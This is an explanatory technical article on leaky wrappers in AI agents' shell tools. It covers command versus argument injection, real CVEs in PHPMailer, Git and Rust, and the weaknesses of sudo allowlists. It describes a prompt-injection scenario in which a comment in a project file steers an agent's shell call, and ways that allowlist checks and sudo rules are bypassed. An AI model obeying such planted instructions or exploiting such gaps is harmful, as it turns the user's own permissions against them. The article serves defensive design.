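# Argument passthrough and leaky wrappers in AI agents' command tools

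## How a tool call becomes a running command

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. Some tools search the web or edit a file. The most general tools run commands, the short lines that programmers type into a terminal to start programs. Because so much useful software can already be run this way, tool builders often write a wrapper, which is a tool, script or program that runs another program on the caller's behalf. For example, a tool named "search files" may be a few lines of code that run a decades-old search program.

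A command-line program receives its instructions as a list of words called arguments. Some arguments are data, such as a file name. Others, called options, change what the program does and usually begin with a dash. In argument passthrough, a wrapper passes its caller's text to the underlying program as arguments, unchanged or barely checked. This can make the wrapper leaky, meaning that its caller can use the underlying program in ways the wrapper's builder didn't intend. For example, a search tool that can also delete files is leaky, even if the underlying search program works as documented.

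These leaks are easiest to understand by tracing a harmless request, "find the Python files in this project", until it becomes a running program.

### From the model to the agent product

On its own, a model "can only propose shell commands", as OpenAI puts it. The agent product is the software that runs those commands, returns the output to the model and repeats until the task is finished.

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes nearly the same request. The user asks for all Python files in the current directory. Claude replies with a structured message that names the `bash` tool and fills in one text field with `ls *.py`. The developer's application runs that text and sends back what the command printed. Claude then either requests another command or answers the user.

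The product can intervene after it receives the message and before it runs the program. It can compare the text with a list of rules, or show an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or reject the action. The action is still only text at this stage, and its effect depends on how the product turns that text into a program.

### A line of text for a shell

In Anthropic's example, the application keeps a Bash process running and writes the line to it. Bash is a shell, a program that reads a line of text, expands and splits it, and starts the programs named in it. The GNU Bash manual page *3.1.1 Shell Operation* divides this process into seven steps, and executing the command is the sixth.

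Bash reads the line and breaks it into words and operators, the symbols that chain commands together or send output to a file. Quotation marks switch off the special meaning of characters inside them. Bash also replaces any alias, a nickname for a command, with the text it stands for. After working out the line's structure, Bash performs expansions. It replaces variable names with their values, and it runs the command inside any command substitution and inserts the output in its place. It splits the results into separate words at the spaces, unless quotation marks prevent it, and replaces a pattern such as `*.py` with the names of matching files. Before running the resulting command, Bash sets up any redirection of input or output and removes those instructions from the argument list.

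So `ls` never receives the pattern `*.py`. In Anthropic's example the directory holds two Python files, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`, and `ls` starts with those two names as its arguments. A more thorough agent might send this line, which searches the subfolders as well:

`find . -name "*.py"`

The quotation marks here stop Bash from expanding the star. Bash removes the marks and passes the four characters `*.py` to `find`, which does its own matching.

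Substitution makes a command hard to check in advance, because a line whose first word names a harmless program can start a different program before the harmless one runs. The open session also makes checking harder. The working directory, variables and any files from earlier commands carry over, as Anthropic explains, so the same line can do different things on different calls.

### An argument list for the operating system

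The other route leaves out the shell. The product gives the operating system a list in which the first item names the program and the rest are its arguments:

`["find", ".", "-name", "*.py"]`

*subprocess*, the Python documentation page on the standard module for starting other programs, describes both routes. By default, Python passes a list of arguments directly to the new program. If the developer turns on the `shell` setting, Python passes a string to `/bin/sh`, the system's standard shell, which treats it as if someone had typed it at the prompt. The page recommends the list for most purposes. Python doesn't expand anything in a list, so `["ls", "*.py"]` makes `ls` look for a file literally named `*.py`, which it normally won't find.

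Agent products have used both routes. OpenAI's *Local shell* documents an older tool, now officially outdated, that takes the second route despite its name: the command arrives already split into arguments, and the sample code runs it without a shell. But an argument list can still start a shell. Bolin's *shell_command tool*, a change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, added a tool that accepts one string where the existing tool accepts a list. Codex runs the string by building a list whose first item is `bash` and whose last item is the string, so a check on the first item would find `bash` whatever the string contained.

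### Command injection and argument injection

The two routes fail in different places. Command injection happens in the shell, when it interprets untrusted text as additional commands. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates this with a program that looks up internet hosts. The developer builds a command line from the program name `nslookup` and a host name supplied by a visitor. If the visitor's text contains a symbol that separates commands, the shell ends the lookup command there and treats the rest as a new command. The developer meant the visitor's text to be data, but the shell receives it and the program name as one string with no boundary between them.

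An argument list keeps its items separate, and no shell acts on them, so a semicolon inside one item is an ordinary character. Python's security note, reworded by CPython's *Clarify implicit launching of shells by subprocess*, concludes that developers can safely pass such characters to the programs they start.

Arguments may be safe from the shell, but the program still has to interpret them. Argument injection happens when a program reads untrusted text as an option instead of as data, with or without a shell. The operating system passes the program only a list of strings, with no record of who wrote each one or whether the author meant it as an option or a file name. In the Python documentation, too, an option and a file name are elements of the same list. Most programs identify options from the string itself, usually by a leading dash, so they can't distinguish an option the developer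 intended from one a stranger supplied.

MITRE's *CWE-88* describes a hypothetical program that runs `ls` on a filename the user provides to show that file's details. The developer accepts only letters, digits, underscores and dashes, which prevents command injection by excluding spaces, semicolons and every other character a shell would act on. But a name can begin with a dash, in which case `ls` reads it as options and can list the whole directory tree. Switching to an argument list would not help, since the name would still begin with a dash. The developer could instead require the name to start with a letter or digit, use the language's own functions to do the listing, or insert `--` before the name, since many programs treat everything after this option terminator as data.

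An unwanted directory listing does little harm, but the same mistake is far more serious when the underlying program has options that write files or start other programs. MITRE also notes that developers tend to assume that only their own options will take effect, and that they may assume this more strongly once they have blocked separate commands. Fixing the better-known flaw can therefore make this one harder to notice.

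Command injection is better known than argument injection. In 2026, GCVE's *CWE-78*, a page in a public database of vulnerabilities, listed 9,934 records under operating-system command injection, while GCVE's *CWE-88* listed 762 under argument injection. This ratio of thirteen to one is weak evidence of how common the two flaws are. People assign the labels by hand, and MITRE's catalogue treats argument injection as a special case of a broader class also called "command injection", so some argument injection cases have probably been labelled as command injection.

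### Whose authority and whose text

A program that an agent starts on someone's computer normally runs with all the permissions of that person's account, because the operating system by default gives a new program the same permissions as the program that started it. It can read every file the user can read, including saved keys and passwords, change or delete the user's work, and connect to the network. `find` gets all of these permissions even when it is only listing Python files, which requires almost none of them.

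Rules inside the agent product do not automatically narrow those rights. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes a rule that forbids an agent's file-reading tool to open the folder where a user keeps login keys. The rule blocks that tool, but it does not stop an ordinary program started through the shell from reading the same folder. Restricting the program itself takes a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system usually enforces.

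All this matters more because people other than the user can influence the text. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. OpenAI's *Shell*, the guide to the company's current command tool, warns that anything an agent fetches over the network may carry hidden instructions. Project files can carry them too. For example, the agent might open one of the Python files it has found, to see what it does, and read a comment containing instructions for AI agents. If the model obeys, its next tool call contains text that an outsider has shaped. That call has the same format as the one before it, and the program it starts will have the same rights.

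MITRE describes a type of command injection in conventional software that closely resembles this situation. A program passes an entire command to the operating system. Its programmer never intended to let an untrusted party choose the command, but overlooked a way for an attacker to supply it. When an agent has a general shell tool, an attacker can supply the command through anything the model reads. The attacker doesn't need to exploit a missing quotation mark or a misread dash, because the model can write whatever command the instructions hidden in that material ask for.

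If an agent can only search files, prompt injection alone gives an attacker some influence over what the agent searches for. To do more, the attacker needs the search text to be treated as something other than search text, and argument injection can make that happen. This makes a leaky wrapper worse than an openly general tool in one respect, because the people who approved it believed they were granting much less access.

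### Principles from before AI

This kind of problem is not new. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) revisits the rules for secure systems that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Several of those rules apply directly to agents.

Least privilege is the principle that a component should hold only the authority its task needs. For the Python request, that means permission to read the file names in one project. Refusal by default means that a system allows only what someone has explicitly permitted. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice, because a legitimate user soon complains if an administrator forgets to permit something. In a system that allows everything not explicitly forbidden, a missing prohibition doesn't disrupt ordinary use, so the first person to notice it may be an attacker.

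Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, which is hard to apply to command tools. An agent product may check only once, when the tool call arrives. The program it starts can then open many files and launch other programs without another such check. According to Smith, least privilege had become a staple of security practice by 2012, but complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

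*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the best-known account of misused authority, recounts a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

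A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each one inadequate. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. It could refuse the entire directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to write there. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler acquired its licence, which made the code wrong without anyone changing it.

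Tymshare first tried a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and its customer's. This would help little with agents, because the two are usually the same. The program and the agent that calls it both run as the user, and the stranger's influence came in earlier, through the text. In Hardy's preferred solution, the caller passes a capability, a token that both identifies a particular file and grants the right to write to it, so the program needs no general permission for the job. A search tool designed this way would receive access to only one project folder.

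### Lists of what may run

Most agent products rely on a simpler mechanism, a list of commands. An allowlist names the commands that may run, and by default the product refuses any others or sends them to a person. A denylist blocks the commands it names and permits the rest. Anthropic recommends allowlists over denylists because a denylist misses any command its author did not anticipate. OpenAI advises developers to use either kind where they can, and to run commands in a sandbox in any case. MITRE says denylists can help detect attacks, but warns against relying on them alone.

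An allowlist can fail when it parses a command differently from the shell that runs it. Anthropic's guide includes a sample check that permits nine common programs and rejects shell operators, but the check can miss an operator with no spaces around it because Bash splits the line differently. Anthropic calls the check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and identifies isolation as the real control.

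What a list covers matters as much as which of the two kinds it is. If it covers program names, permitting `find` permits everything `find` can do, including deleting files and starting other programs. If it covers options, it can limit `find` to matching names, but the author of the list must know every option of the program, including any that a later version adds. A list can also cover values, such as the folder where the search begins, but a value can look correct and still be unsafe. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a path that appears to be inside the permitted folder is a link to payroll data somewhere else. Finally, a list can cover effects, meaning the files the running program may open and the addresses it may contact, regardless of its command line.

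Each step along that range moves the check closer to what the command actually does, and usually makes the check harder to build. A rule about names inspects a word before Bash has expanded the line, while a rule about effects has to hold while the program is running. Wherever a developer places the check, its value depends on whether what the guard checked is the same as what runs.

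## Three injection flaws in ordinary software, 2016 to 2024

Ordinary software was passing strangers' text to command-line programs long before AI agents did. Three flaws show how this went wrong even when developers had taken precautions. PHPMailer, an email library, validated the text. Git, a tool for managing source code, passed it as part of an argument list. The programming language Rust did the same and added protection for special characters. In each case an attacker could still run programs on someone else's computer.

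### The official classes and their rankings

MITRE defines CWE-78, command injection, as building all or part of an operating-system command from input that outsiders can influence, without neutralizing special elements that could change the command. CWE-88, argument injection, applies when a product builds a command string for another component but doesn't "properly delimit the intended arguments, options, or switches". That wording fits the PHPMailer flaw well but the Git flaw poorly, because Git never built a string. But MITRE files similar cases under CWE-88, including a Python tool that avoided command injection when it ran Git but let through input beginning with a dash.

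Command injection came ninth in MITRE's latest yearly ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, down from seventh the year before. The ranking combines how often a weakness appears in published vulnerability records with the average severity of those vulnerabilities. Argument injection is not on the list, although its parent class, CWE-77, came 23rd.

Command injection ranks higher among flaws that attackers are known to have used. It came first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which analyses 182 records from the catalogue of such flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MITRE cautions that some kinds of attack are easier to detect than others, so the order partly reflects what defenders notice.

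In 2024, CISA and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate command injection flaws before shipping their products, in an alert from the "secure by design" series. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers had exploited such flaws that year in network products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The agencies blamed manufacturers who "fail to properly validate and sanitize user input" when constructing commands.

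CISA returned to the theme in August 2026. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue belong to weakness types that have appeared in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA attributes their persistence to a failure of organizational culture rather than to technical difficulty. That may be right about most of them, but it is less convincing for PHPMailer, which did validate its input, or for Rust, whose developers looked for a complete technical solution and didn't find one.

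### PHPMailer: an email address that became extra arguments

PHPMailer is a library that websites written in PHP use to send email. By default, it calls PHP's built-in `mail()` function, which starts a separate mail program, usually sendmail, through a shell. According to PHPMailer's *About the CVE 2016 10033 and CVE 2016 10045 vulnerabilities*, if the website had not set a separate sender, the library put the "From" address after sendmail's option for the sender and passed the result to `mail()` as a string of additional parameters. On many contact forms, visitors typed the "From" address themselves.

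PHPMailer checked that the address was valid before using it, and its developers assumed that a valid address would reach sendmail as one harmless argument. But MITRE, which uses PHPMailer as its real-world example of argument injection, points out that a valid address can contain spaces. An attacker could therefore write a valid address that the shell would split into several arguments, including sendmail options that let the attacker run code on the web server.

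The security researcher Dawid Golunski reported the flaw in December 2016, and it became CVE-2016-10033 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A site that used PHPMailer was vulnerable only if it used the default way of sending, took the "From" address from a visitor and left the separate sender unset. Sites that ran the mail server Postfix escaped this attack because Postfix lacks one of the options involved, though PHPMailer's maintainers warned against relying on that. The maintainers also found the flaw in other PHP email software, including Swiftmailer and Roundcube. stack.watch's *phpmailerproject phpmailer CVE-2016-10033 vulnerability in Phpmailerproject and Other Products* (2016) notes that the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, where CISA calls it command injection. Both that label and "argument injection" are reasonable, because a shell split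 the input into separate arguments, and sendmail treated some of those arguments as harmful options.

PHPMailer's first fix came in version 5.2.18, according to the project's advisory on GitHub. It escaped the address, marking special characters so that the shell would treat them as data. The fix used `escapeshellarg()`, a PHP function that puts quotation marks around a value and escapes any quotation marks inside it. The shell should then read the whole value as one argument.

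This would have worked on its own, but `mail()` already applied a second PHP function, `escapeshellcmd()`, which escapes special characters throughout a finished command. The two functions interfere because an escape character is itself a special character. Suppose the first function puts a backslash before a quotation mark so that the shell will treat the mark as data. The second function puts another backslash in front of that one. The shell then reads the two backslashes as one ordinary backslash, and the quotation mark becomes special again. As a result, text that the first function had enclosed in quotation marks can end up outside them.

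Each function works correctly on its own, so testing them separately would not reveal the flaw, which comes from combining them. `escapeshellarg()` produces text meant for a shell, but its output went to another escaping function, which treated it as unescaped text.

On 28 December 2016 Solar Designer (2016), replying to Golunski on a public security mailing list, wrote that "the fix" for the first flaw "might be incomplete". Golunski had also found the problem, which became CVE-2016-10045. An exploit appeared on an open mailing list the same day, so attackers could read how it worked before users had time to update. The vulnerability record that Nemec (2017) copied into Red Hat's bug tracker, in *Bug 1412216 (CVE-2016-10045)*, attributes the second flaw to an incorrect fix for the first.

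For the second repair, in version 5.2.20, PHPMailer's maintainers gave up on escaping and rejected any sender address that could be dangerous, including some that the email standards allow. They had concluded that PHP's escaping functions could not be considered safe, especially across platforms, because they rely on assumptions about the shell, such as which character it uses for escaping. They thought the proper repair was to change PHP itself so that `mail()` accepted a list of separate parameters or, better still, started sendmail without a shell.

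### Git: a host name that became an option

In Git, the step that failed ran without a shell from the start. Git is a version-control system, which records changes to source code and copies projects between computers. It makes some of those copies using another program, `ssh`, which opens a secure connection to a remote machine.

Junio Hamano (2017), Git's maintainer, describes the design in *connect*, the note that accompanied the repair. When a user fetches a project from an address beginning with `ssh://`, Git splits the address into parts such as the host name and the port. It then builds an argument list containing the connection program, any options that program needs, the host name, and the command to run on the remote machine. Secure-coding guides recommend this approach.

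If the host name in an address given to Git began with a dash, `ssh` treated it as an option. Git's developers had assumed that `ssh` would read any text in that position as a host name. Ubuntu's *CVE-2017-1000117* (2017) explains that a malicious address could make `ssh` run any program already on the victim's machine.

A Git project can include a file that lists the addresses of other projects it depends on, and Git can fetch these along with the main project. An attacker could put the malicious address in that file, so the victim didn't need to type or even see the address. Prompt injection reaches an agent in much the same way, since the user asks for something ordinary and the dangerous text arrives with the requested material.

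The fix made Git refuse any host name that begins with a dash. Hamano expected this to affect no real use. The fix was released on 10 August 2017 in Git 2.14.1 and updates to seven older release lines. In the announcement, *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.14.1, v2.13.5, and others* (2017), Hamano wrote that Git would also refuse repository names that begin with a dash. It would likewise refuse host names and port numbers that begin with a dash when passing them to a proxy command, a program that a user can configure to make the connection.

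Git's developers checked the host name themselves before passing it to a proxy command because they couldn't control how someone else's proxy program would read its arguments. An option terminator, `--`, protects data only if the receiving program recognizes it, while refusing a host name within Git works regardless of which proxy program is used.

Two other version-control systems, Subversion and Mercurial, had similar flaws and released their fixes together with Git's. Git's fix did not protect separate programs that built their own `ssh` commands, so each of these wrappers needed its own check. git-annex, which manages large files with Git, fixed the same mistake eight days after Git did, according to its *CVE-2017-12976* (2017). Launchpad's *CVE 2017-17831* records the mistake in Git LFS, another large-file tool.

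This kind of mistake has persisted in software that runs Git. In 2025 a server that gives AI agents access to Git had a related flaw. In August 2026 GCVE's database listed an advisory about GitPython, a library for running Git from Python programs. GitPython had forwarded options to a Git command without checking them, so a caller could overwrite arbitrary files.

Red Hat's record of the 2017 flaw, *Bug 1480386 (CVE-2017-1000117)* (Jay, 2017), is titled "Command injection via malicious ssh URLs", although the flaw was argument injection. The label matters because a developer looking for command injection will check whether the code starts a shell, and Git's code would have passed that check.

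### Rust and Windows: a list that became a string again

Rust's standard library includes `Command`, a component for starting other programs. Its documentation guaranteed that the new program would receive its arguments exactly as the developer supplied them and that no shell would evaluate them (Albini, 2024, *CVE-2024-24576*). Developers could reasonably conclude that untrusted text was safe to pass as an argument.

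Unix-like systems pass a new program its arguments as a list, so the first promise is easy to keep. Windows passes them as a single string, which the program has to split itself. Rust therefore had to join the developer's list into a string, adding quotation marks and escapes so that the receiving program could recover the original items. This usually works, because most Windows programs split the string by roughly the same rules.

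Batch files are an exception. A batch file is a script of Windows commands, and Windows needs its command interpreter, `cmd.exe`, to run one. Suppose a website passes a customer's name to a batch file that produces a report. The developer has asked for one program with one argument, not a shell, but RyotaK (2024) explains in *BatBadBut* that Windows starts `cmd.exe` anyway. `cmd.exe` is a shell with its own rules for splitting and escaping, so protection written for ordinary programs could fail, and part of the customer's name could run as a command.

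RyotaK, a security engineer at the Japanese company Flatt Security, found the BatBadBut flaw in several programming languages. The name is a pun on the flaw involving batch files and being bad, but not the worst. Most applications were unaffected, because an attacker needed to control an argument to a batch file on Windows. Rust's team rated the flaw critical for programs that met those conditions. In some languages, a developer could run a batch file by accident. If the code gave a program's name without its file extension, Windows might run a batch file of the same name.

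The general hazard was not new. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, noted in 2024 that Microsoft had documented some of the difficulties of quoting Windows arguments as early as 2011. The official CVE record lists the Rust flaw under both CWE-78 and CWE-88, which seems right because the untrusted text started out as an argument and a shell turned it into a command.

Rust's developers could not find a way to escape every argument correctly for `cmd.exe`. In version 1.77.2, released in April 2024, they improved the escaping and made `Command` return an error whenever it couldn't escape an argument safely. This kept the promise in the documentation, but a program might now fail on an argument that its developer considered legitimate.

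Rust had to extend the repair about five months later. Rust had applied its special escaping only when the program's name ended in one of the two batch-file extensions. Windows cleans up file names before using them, so some names that didn't match Rust's test still led to a batch file. Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024) announced a second repair, in version 1.81.0, that covered those names. The group rated this flaw low in severity because exploiting it required unusual conditions.

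Haskell needed a second repair for the same reason. Haskell's *process* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to `cmd.exe`, whose parsing is complex and poorly documented. Any repair is hard to verify because its author has to reproduce rules that nobody has written down completely.

The maintainers of other languages disagreed about who should fix this. In RyotaK's April 2024 list of nine affected languages, Haskell, Node.js, PHP and Rust had patches. Erlang, Go, Python and Ruby had documentation changes, and Java's maintainers had decided not to fix the problem. Python's maintainers reworded their security note about shells as part of this response.

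Because Windows starts the shell, language maintainers who try to compensate take on responsibility for parsing rules they don't control. Documenting the risk instead avoids this, but it leaves the escaping to individual developers, who are unlikely to do better than the maintainers of Rust and Haskell did on their first attempts. RyotaK's own procedure makes five changes to each argument, and RyotaK was unsure whether it was the best approach.

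### The standard advice and its limits

MITRE's first recommendation against command injection is to use a library call instead of an external program where possible. PHPMailer could also send mail by connecting directly to a mail server, without running shell commands, so sites that used this option were safe. However, `mail()` also looks like a library call, and a developer can't tell from its name that it builds a command line and passes it to a shell. The recommendation helps only if the library does the work itself, and developers may have to read the library's code to find out.

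The next recommendation is to pass arguments as a list instead of a string. MITRE rates this as highly effective, and it would have prevented the shell from splitting PHPMailer's sender address. Git already passed a list, but `ssh` misread one of its items. Rust also had a list, but Windows had no way to pass it to another program as a list. In its advice on command injection, MITRE supports structured calls by noting that the Windows function `CreateProcess` accepts only one command at a time. This limit gives little protection when the command is a batch file, because Windows then starts an interpreter that can run many commands.

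Developers can keep some data off the command line. MITRE suggests passing arguments through a file or standard input, the channel through which programs receive text while running, if the program supports it. Developers can also keep outsiders' text out of sensitive positions. PHPMailer's maintainers advise developers to send contact-form messages from a fixed address belonging to the website and to put the visitor's address in the "Reply-To" field. The recipient can still reply to the visitor, but the visitor no longer influences sendmail's arguments.

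Validation should consider what a value means as well as which characters it contains. MITRE gives the example of a colour field, where "boat" consists entirely of harmless letters but is not a colour. PHPMailer did check meaning, and the address it accepted was a valid email address, but the check ignored how a shell and sendmail would interpret the same text. A developer therefore has to check both that a value is what the user was supposed to supply and that every program receiving it will interpret it that way.

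A safeguard can also fail because it runs too early. MITRE recommends converting input to its final, standard form before checking it, and checking combined data after the parts are joined. Rust's first fix checked a file name before Windows had cleaned it up, and PHPMailer's protected a value that another function then changed.

MITRE and PHPMailer's maintainers disagree about escaping. MITRE considers proper escaping and quoting the most effective way to prevent command injection, and treats input validation as a secondary defence. PHPMailer's maintainers decided that the available escaping functions were unsafe and that only strict limits on the address would be enough. The three cases support the maintainers' view, at least where a developer doesn't control every program that will parse the text. All three repairs refuse some input. PHPMailer rejects certain sender addresses, Git rejects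 host names with a leading dash, and Rust returns an error for arguments it cannot escape.

Refusing a value does little harm when the value is useless, as with the host names Git refuses. It does more harm when the text is supposed to be free-form. MITRE gives the example of an email subject line, which may legitimately contain semicolons and other characters that a shell would act on. Deleting them would make the command safer but corrupt the subject line. Many of the values agents supply are also free-form. A search tool, for example, has to accept patterns that contain punctuation, and sometimes patterns that begin with a dash, because those strings occur in the files people want to search.

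## sudo: permitting one command and forbidding another

Decades before AI agents existed, Unix administrators were writing lists of permitted and forbidden commands for sudo, a program that lets a user run chosen commands with another account's authority. Sudo is the longest-running test of such lists, and its manual explains which kinds of rule don't work.

### What a rule permits

Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote sudo around 1980 at the State University of New York at Buffalo, according to Sudo's *A Brief History of Sudo*. Administrators there used the `su` command to become root, the account with full control of a machine, and stayed root until they switched back. Coggeshall recalled in Hackaday's *Interview inventing the Unix sudo command* (2014) that it was too easy to forget this and damage the system by accident. Sudo let them run a single command as root and otherwise remain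 ordinary users.

Sudo was originally meant to guard against carelessness. Organizations now also use it to give people some of root's privileges, and a rule written for that purpose has to work even when the user is trying to gain the rest.

The rules are in a file named `sudoers`. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of the official manual, gives their structure as "who where = (as_whom) what", with this example:

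`dgb boulder = (operator) /bin/ls, /bin/kill, /usr/bin/lprm`

Under this rule, the user dgb can run three programs as the user operator on the machine boulder. If a rule doesn't name an account to run commands as, they run as root. Sudo refuses any command that no rule permits, so the file works as an allowlist.

A rule can also list arguments, which the user's arguments then have to match. A rule that lists none is the shortest to write and the most permissive, because it allows any arguments. To forbid arguments, the administrator has to add an empty pair of quotation marks.

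*Configuration recommendations of a GNU/Linux system*, from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that a single argument can change what a program does and which files it touches. Its example is `dmesg`, which prints messages from the operating system's kernel. An administrator might let someone run `dmesg` as root to read those messages, but the program also has an option for reading other files. ANSSI's rule therefore permits `dmesg` only without arguments.

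Programs also take instructions from environment variables, named settings they inherit from whatever started them. By default, sudo gives a command a small fresh set of variables, plus any the administrator has chosen to keep. The administrator can instead have sudo pass on every variable except those known to be dangerous. The manual discourages this, since nobody can block every dangerous variable. Anthropic prefers allowlists of commands for the same reason.

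### Subtracting from "all"

Some administrators want to give a colleague nearly everything. The manual has an example of such a rule:

`bill ALL = ALL, !SU, !SHELLS`

The first `ALL` means every machine and the second means every command. The exclamation marks exclude two groups of commands that the administrator defined elsewhere in the file, one for `su` and one for shells. The rule is meant to let Bill do any administrative job without getting a root shell, where he could run commands that sudo neither checks nor logs.

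According to the manual, subtracting commands from `ALL` is "generally not effective", and such restrictions are "advisory at best". The rule blocks only certain file names, so a user can copy a forbidden program to a new name or start it from inside a permitted one. Adding more names wouldn't prevent the effect the administrator wanted to forbid, because the user could also write a program that opens a root shell.

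People knew this by 2002, when Long quoted the warning in *the !*, a message to sudo's mailing list, and asked how else to keep a group of users away from shells. In 2013, a change to the manual distributed by CentOS, a version of Linux, added an explanation of the exclamation mark. The mark excludes something from a larger set, so a rule that contains only an exclusion permits nothing.

Exclusion works better when the rule permits only a small set of commands to begin with. In another of the manual's examples, John may change the password of any user except root. The rule permits one program, `passwd`, with one argument made up of letters, digits and underscores, and then excludes the argument `root`. John could evade a ban on a program by copying it to a new name, but he can't make `passwd` treat another word as the name of the root account.

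ANSSI nevertheless advises against any exclusion in sudo's rules. This prohibits some rules that work, but it is easy to follow and check. ComplianceAsCode, a project that turns security guides into automated tests, tests for exclusions but has no test for ANSSI's advice to limit which commands may start others. A test can find exclusions by searching the file for exclamation marks, but checking which commands may start others would require knowing what each permitted program does.

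A rule description published by ATO Pathways offers no automatic fix for exclusions, on the grounds that they indicate a problem in the design of the rules. Deleting them would leave Bill with `ALL`, so the administrator has to work out which commands Bill needs and list those.

### A wildcard that covers a second file

A list of permitted commands can still permit too much. Suppose the operators of a server need to read its main log, `/var/log/messages`. The system regularly sets old logs aside under names such as `messages.1`, so the administrator writes a rule with a wildcard, a star that stands for any further characters:

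`%operator ALL = /bin/cat /var/log/messages*`

`cat` prints the contents of the files named in its arguments. The percent sign means the rule applies to a group of users. The rule doesn't specify an account to run the command as, so `cat` runs as root.

The shell splits the operator's command line into arguments before sudo runs. Sudo joins those arguments into one string and compares it with the pattern `/var/log/messages*`, in which the star matches any characters, including spaces and slashes. The star therefore also matches a second file name typed after the log. The manual's example is `/etc/shadow`, which stores users' hashed passwords. `cat` receives the two file names as separate arguments and prints both files.

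The mistake here is in the check, which looks at the arguments as one string, where the boundary between two file names is just another space. `cat` itself reads its arguments correctly. Rust's flaw on Windows also involved a list that became a string, but in that case the program that ran misread the string.

The manual repairs the rule with a regular expression, a more exact kind of pattern:

`%operator ALL = /bin/cat ^/var/log/messages[^[:space:]]*$`

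The `^` and `$` make the pattern cover the whole string. The bracketed part matches any character except white space, and the star after it allows any number of those. A second file name would need a space before it, so the pattern can match only one file.

In Launchpad's *Entries in sudoers files that include * do not behave like shell globs*, a bug report on the same log-file rule, the reporter complains about the original behaviour and says that most users don't expect the star to reach protected files. Their surprise is understandable, because a star is much more permissive in a sudo rule's arguments than in a shell or in the part of the rule that names the program. In a shell, it matches the names of existing files, and in the program's name, it doesn't match a slash.

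Wildcards can also let in options. One of the manual's rules allows a user named Pete to change anyone's password except root's. The rule requires the arguments to begin with a letter, which prevents an option from coming first, but on some systems `passwd` also accepts options after the user name, and the rule's `*` matches those. Sudo matches the arguments as one string, so the letter requirement applies only to the start of the first argument. Git's fix, which refused any host name with a leading dash, worked because Git checked the host name separately.

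For anything complicated, the manual recommends processing the command line in a separate script instead of in the rules. That script is another wrapper, and its author must also avoid argument passthrough.

sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo in Rust, is stricter. It doesn't support wildcards in arguments, "to prevent a common configuration mistake". According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it doesn't match commands with regular expressions either, so the manual's fix isn't available. This affects many machines, because Ubuntu made sudo-rs its default in version 25.10 (*Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka*). Without patterns, an administrator has to either list every permitted set of arguments, which is safer than using a wildcard, or permit all arguments, which is less safe. The benefit therefore depends on how much trouble administrators are willing to take.

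### Programs that start other programs

Even an exact rule controls only how a program starts. Many text editors, mail programs and pagers (programs that show long text one screen at a time) let the user open a shell from inside the program, a feature called a shell escape. If the program is running as root, the shell runs as root too, and by default sudo neither checks nor logs the commands typed into it.

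Arch Linux's current copy of the manual lists four approaches, which it names restrict, intercept, log and noexec.

Restricting means not permitting programs that can run arbitrary commands. This needs no special mechanism, and some editors have a restricted mode without shell escapes. But so many programs offer shell escapes that the manual describes limiting users to programs without them as "often unworkable".

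Sudo's intercept feature checks its rules again each time a permitted program tries to start another one. *Sudo 1.9.8: intercepting commands* (2021) described it as a step beyond logging, since it can stop the second program from running. An administrator could let someone open a root shell and still limit the commands available inside it.

Sudo can do this in two ways. The older and more portable way is to load a small library into the permitted program. The library replaces the standard functions for starting other programs with versions that check with sudo first. It has no effect on programs that have their own built-in copies of those functions. The operating system also ignores such libraries when it starts certain programs that gain extra rights when run, so by default sudo refuses to start those programs in intercept mode.

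The other way works only on Linux. Sudo uses two features of the kernel, the core of the operating system, to stop a program when it sends the kernel a request to start another. This covers programs with built-in copies of the functions, because they have to make the same request. It misses a less common form of the request, and it prevents debuggers from working, because they rely on one of the same features.

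Intercept also has a timing problem. Sudo checks the arguments just before the kernel starts the program, and a hostile program may be able to change them in between. Since version 1.9.12, the Linux method has included a second check, which the library method lacks. For this check, sudo lets the kernel load the new program but holds it before its first instruction. It then compares the program's path, arguments and environment with the ones it approved, and kills the program if they differ.

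This second check is close to what a guard for an agent ought to do, because it examines the program that is about to run instead of a description of it. But intercept checks programs only when they start, so it can't control commands built into the shell or stop a root shell from reading or changing a sensitive file.

Logging lets the second program run and records it. Sudo can save everything a session displays, and it can write an entry each time a permitted program starts another. Those entries depend on the same mechanisms as `intercept`, so they miss the same things. Someone with a root shell can also alter a log on the same machine, though sudo can send its logs to another one. ANSSI describes a broader alternative, having the operating system record every new process, but warns that this can produce a huge volume of logs.

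Noexec forbids the permitted program from starting any other program. On most systems it does this with a preloaded library. ANSSI recommends noexec as the default, with a short list of exceptions for commands that need to start others. It cautions that a program can get around the library by calling the kernel directly, but this doesn't apply to the current version on Linux, where a filter in the kernel refuses the request. sudo-rs supports noexec on Linux but not on FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, because its developers can't give the same guarantees there.

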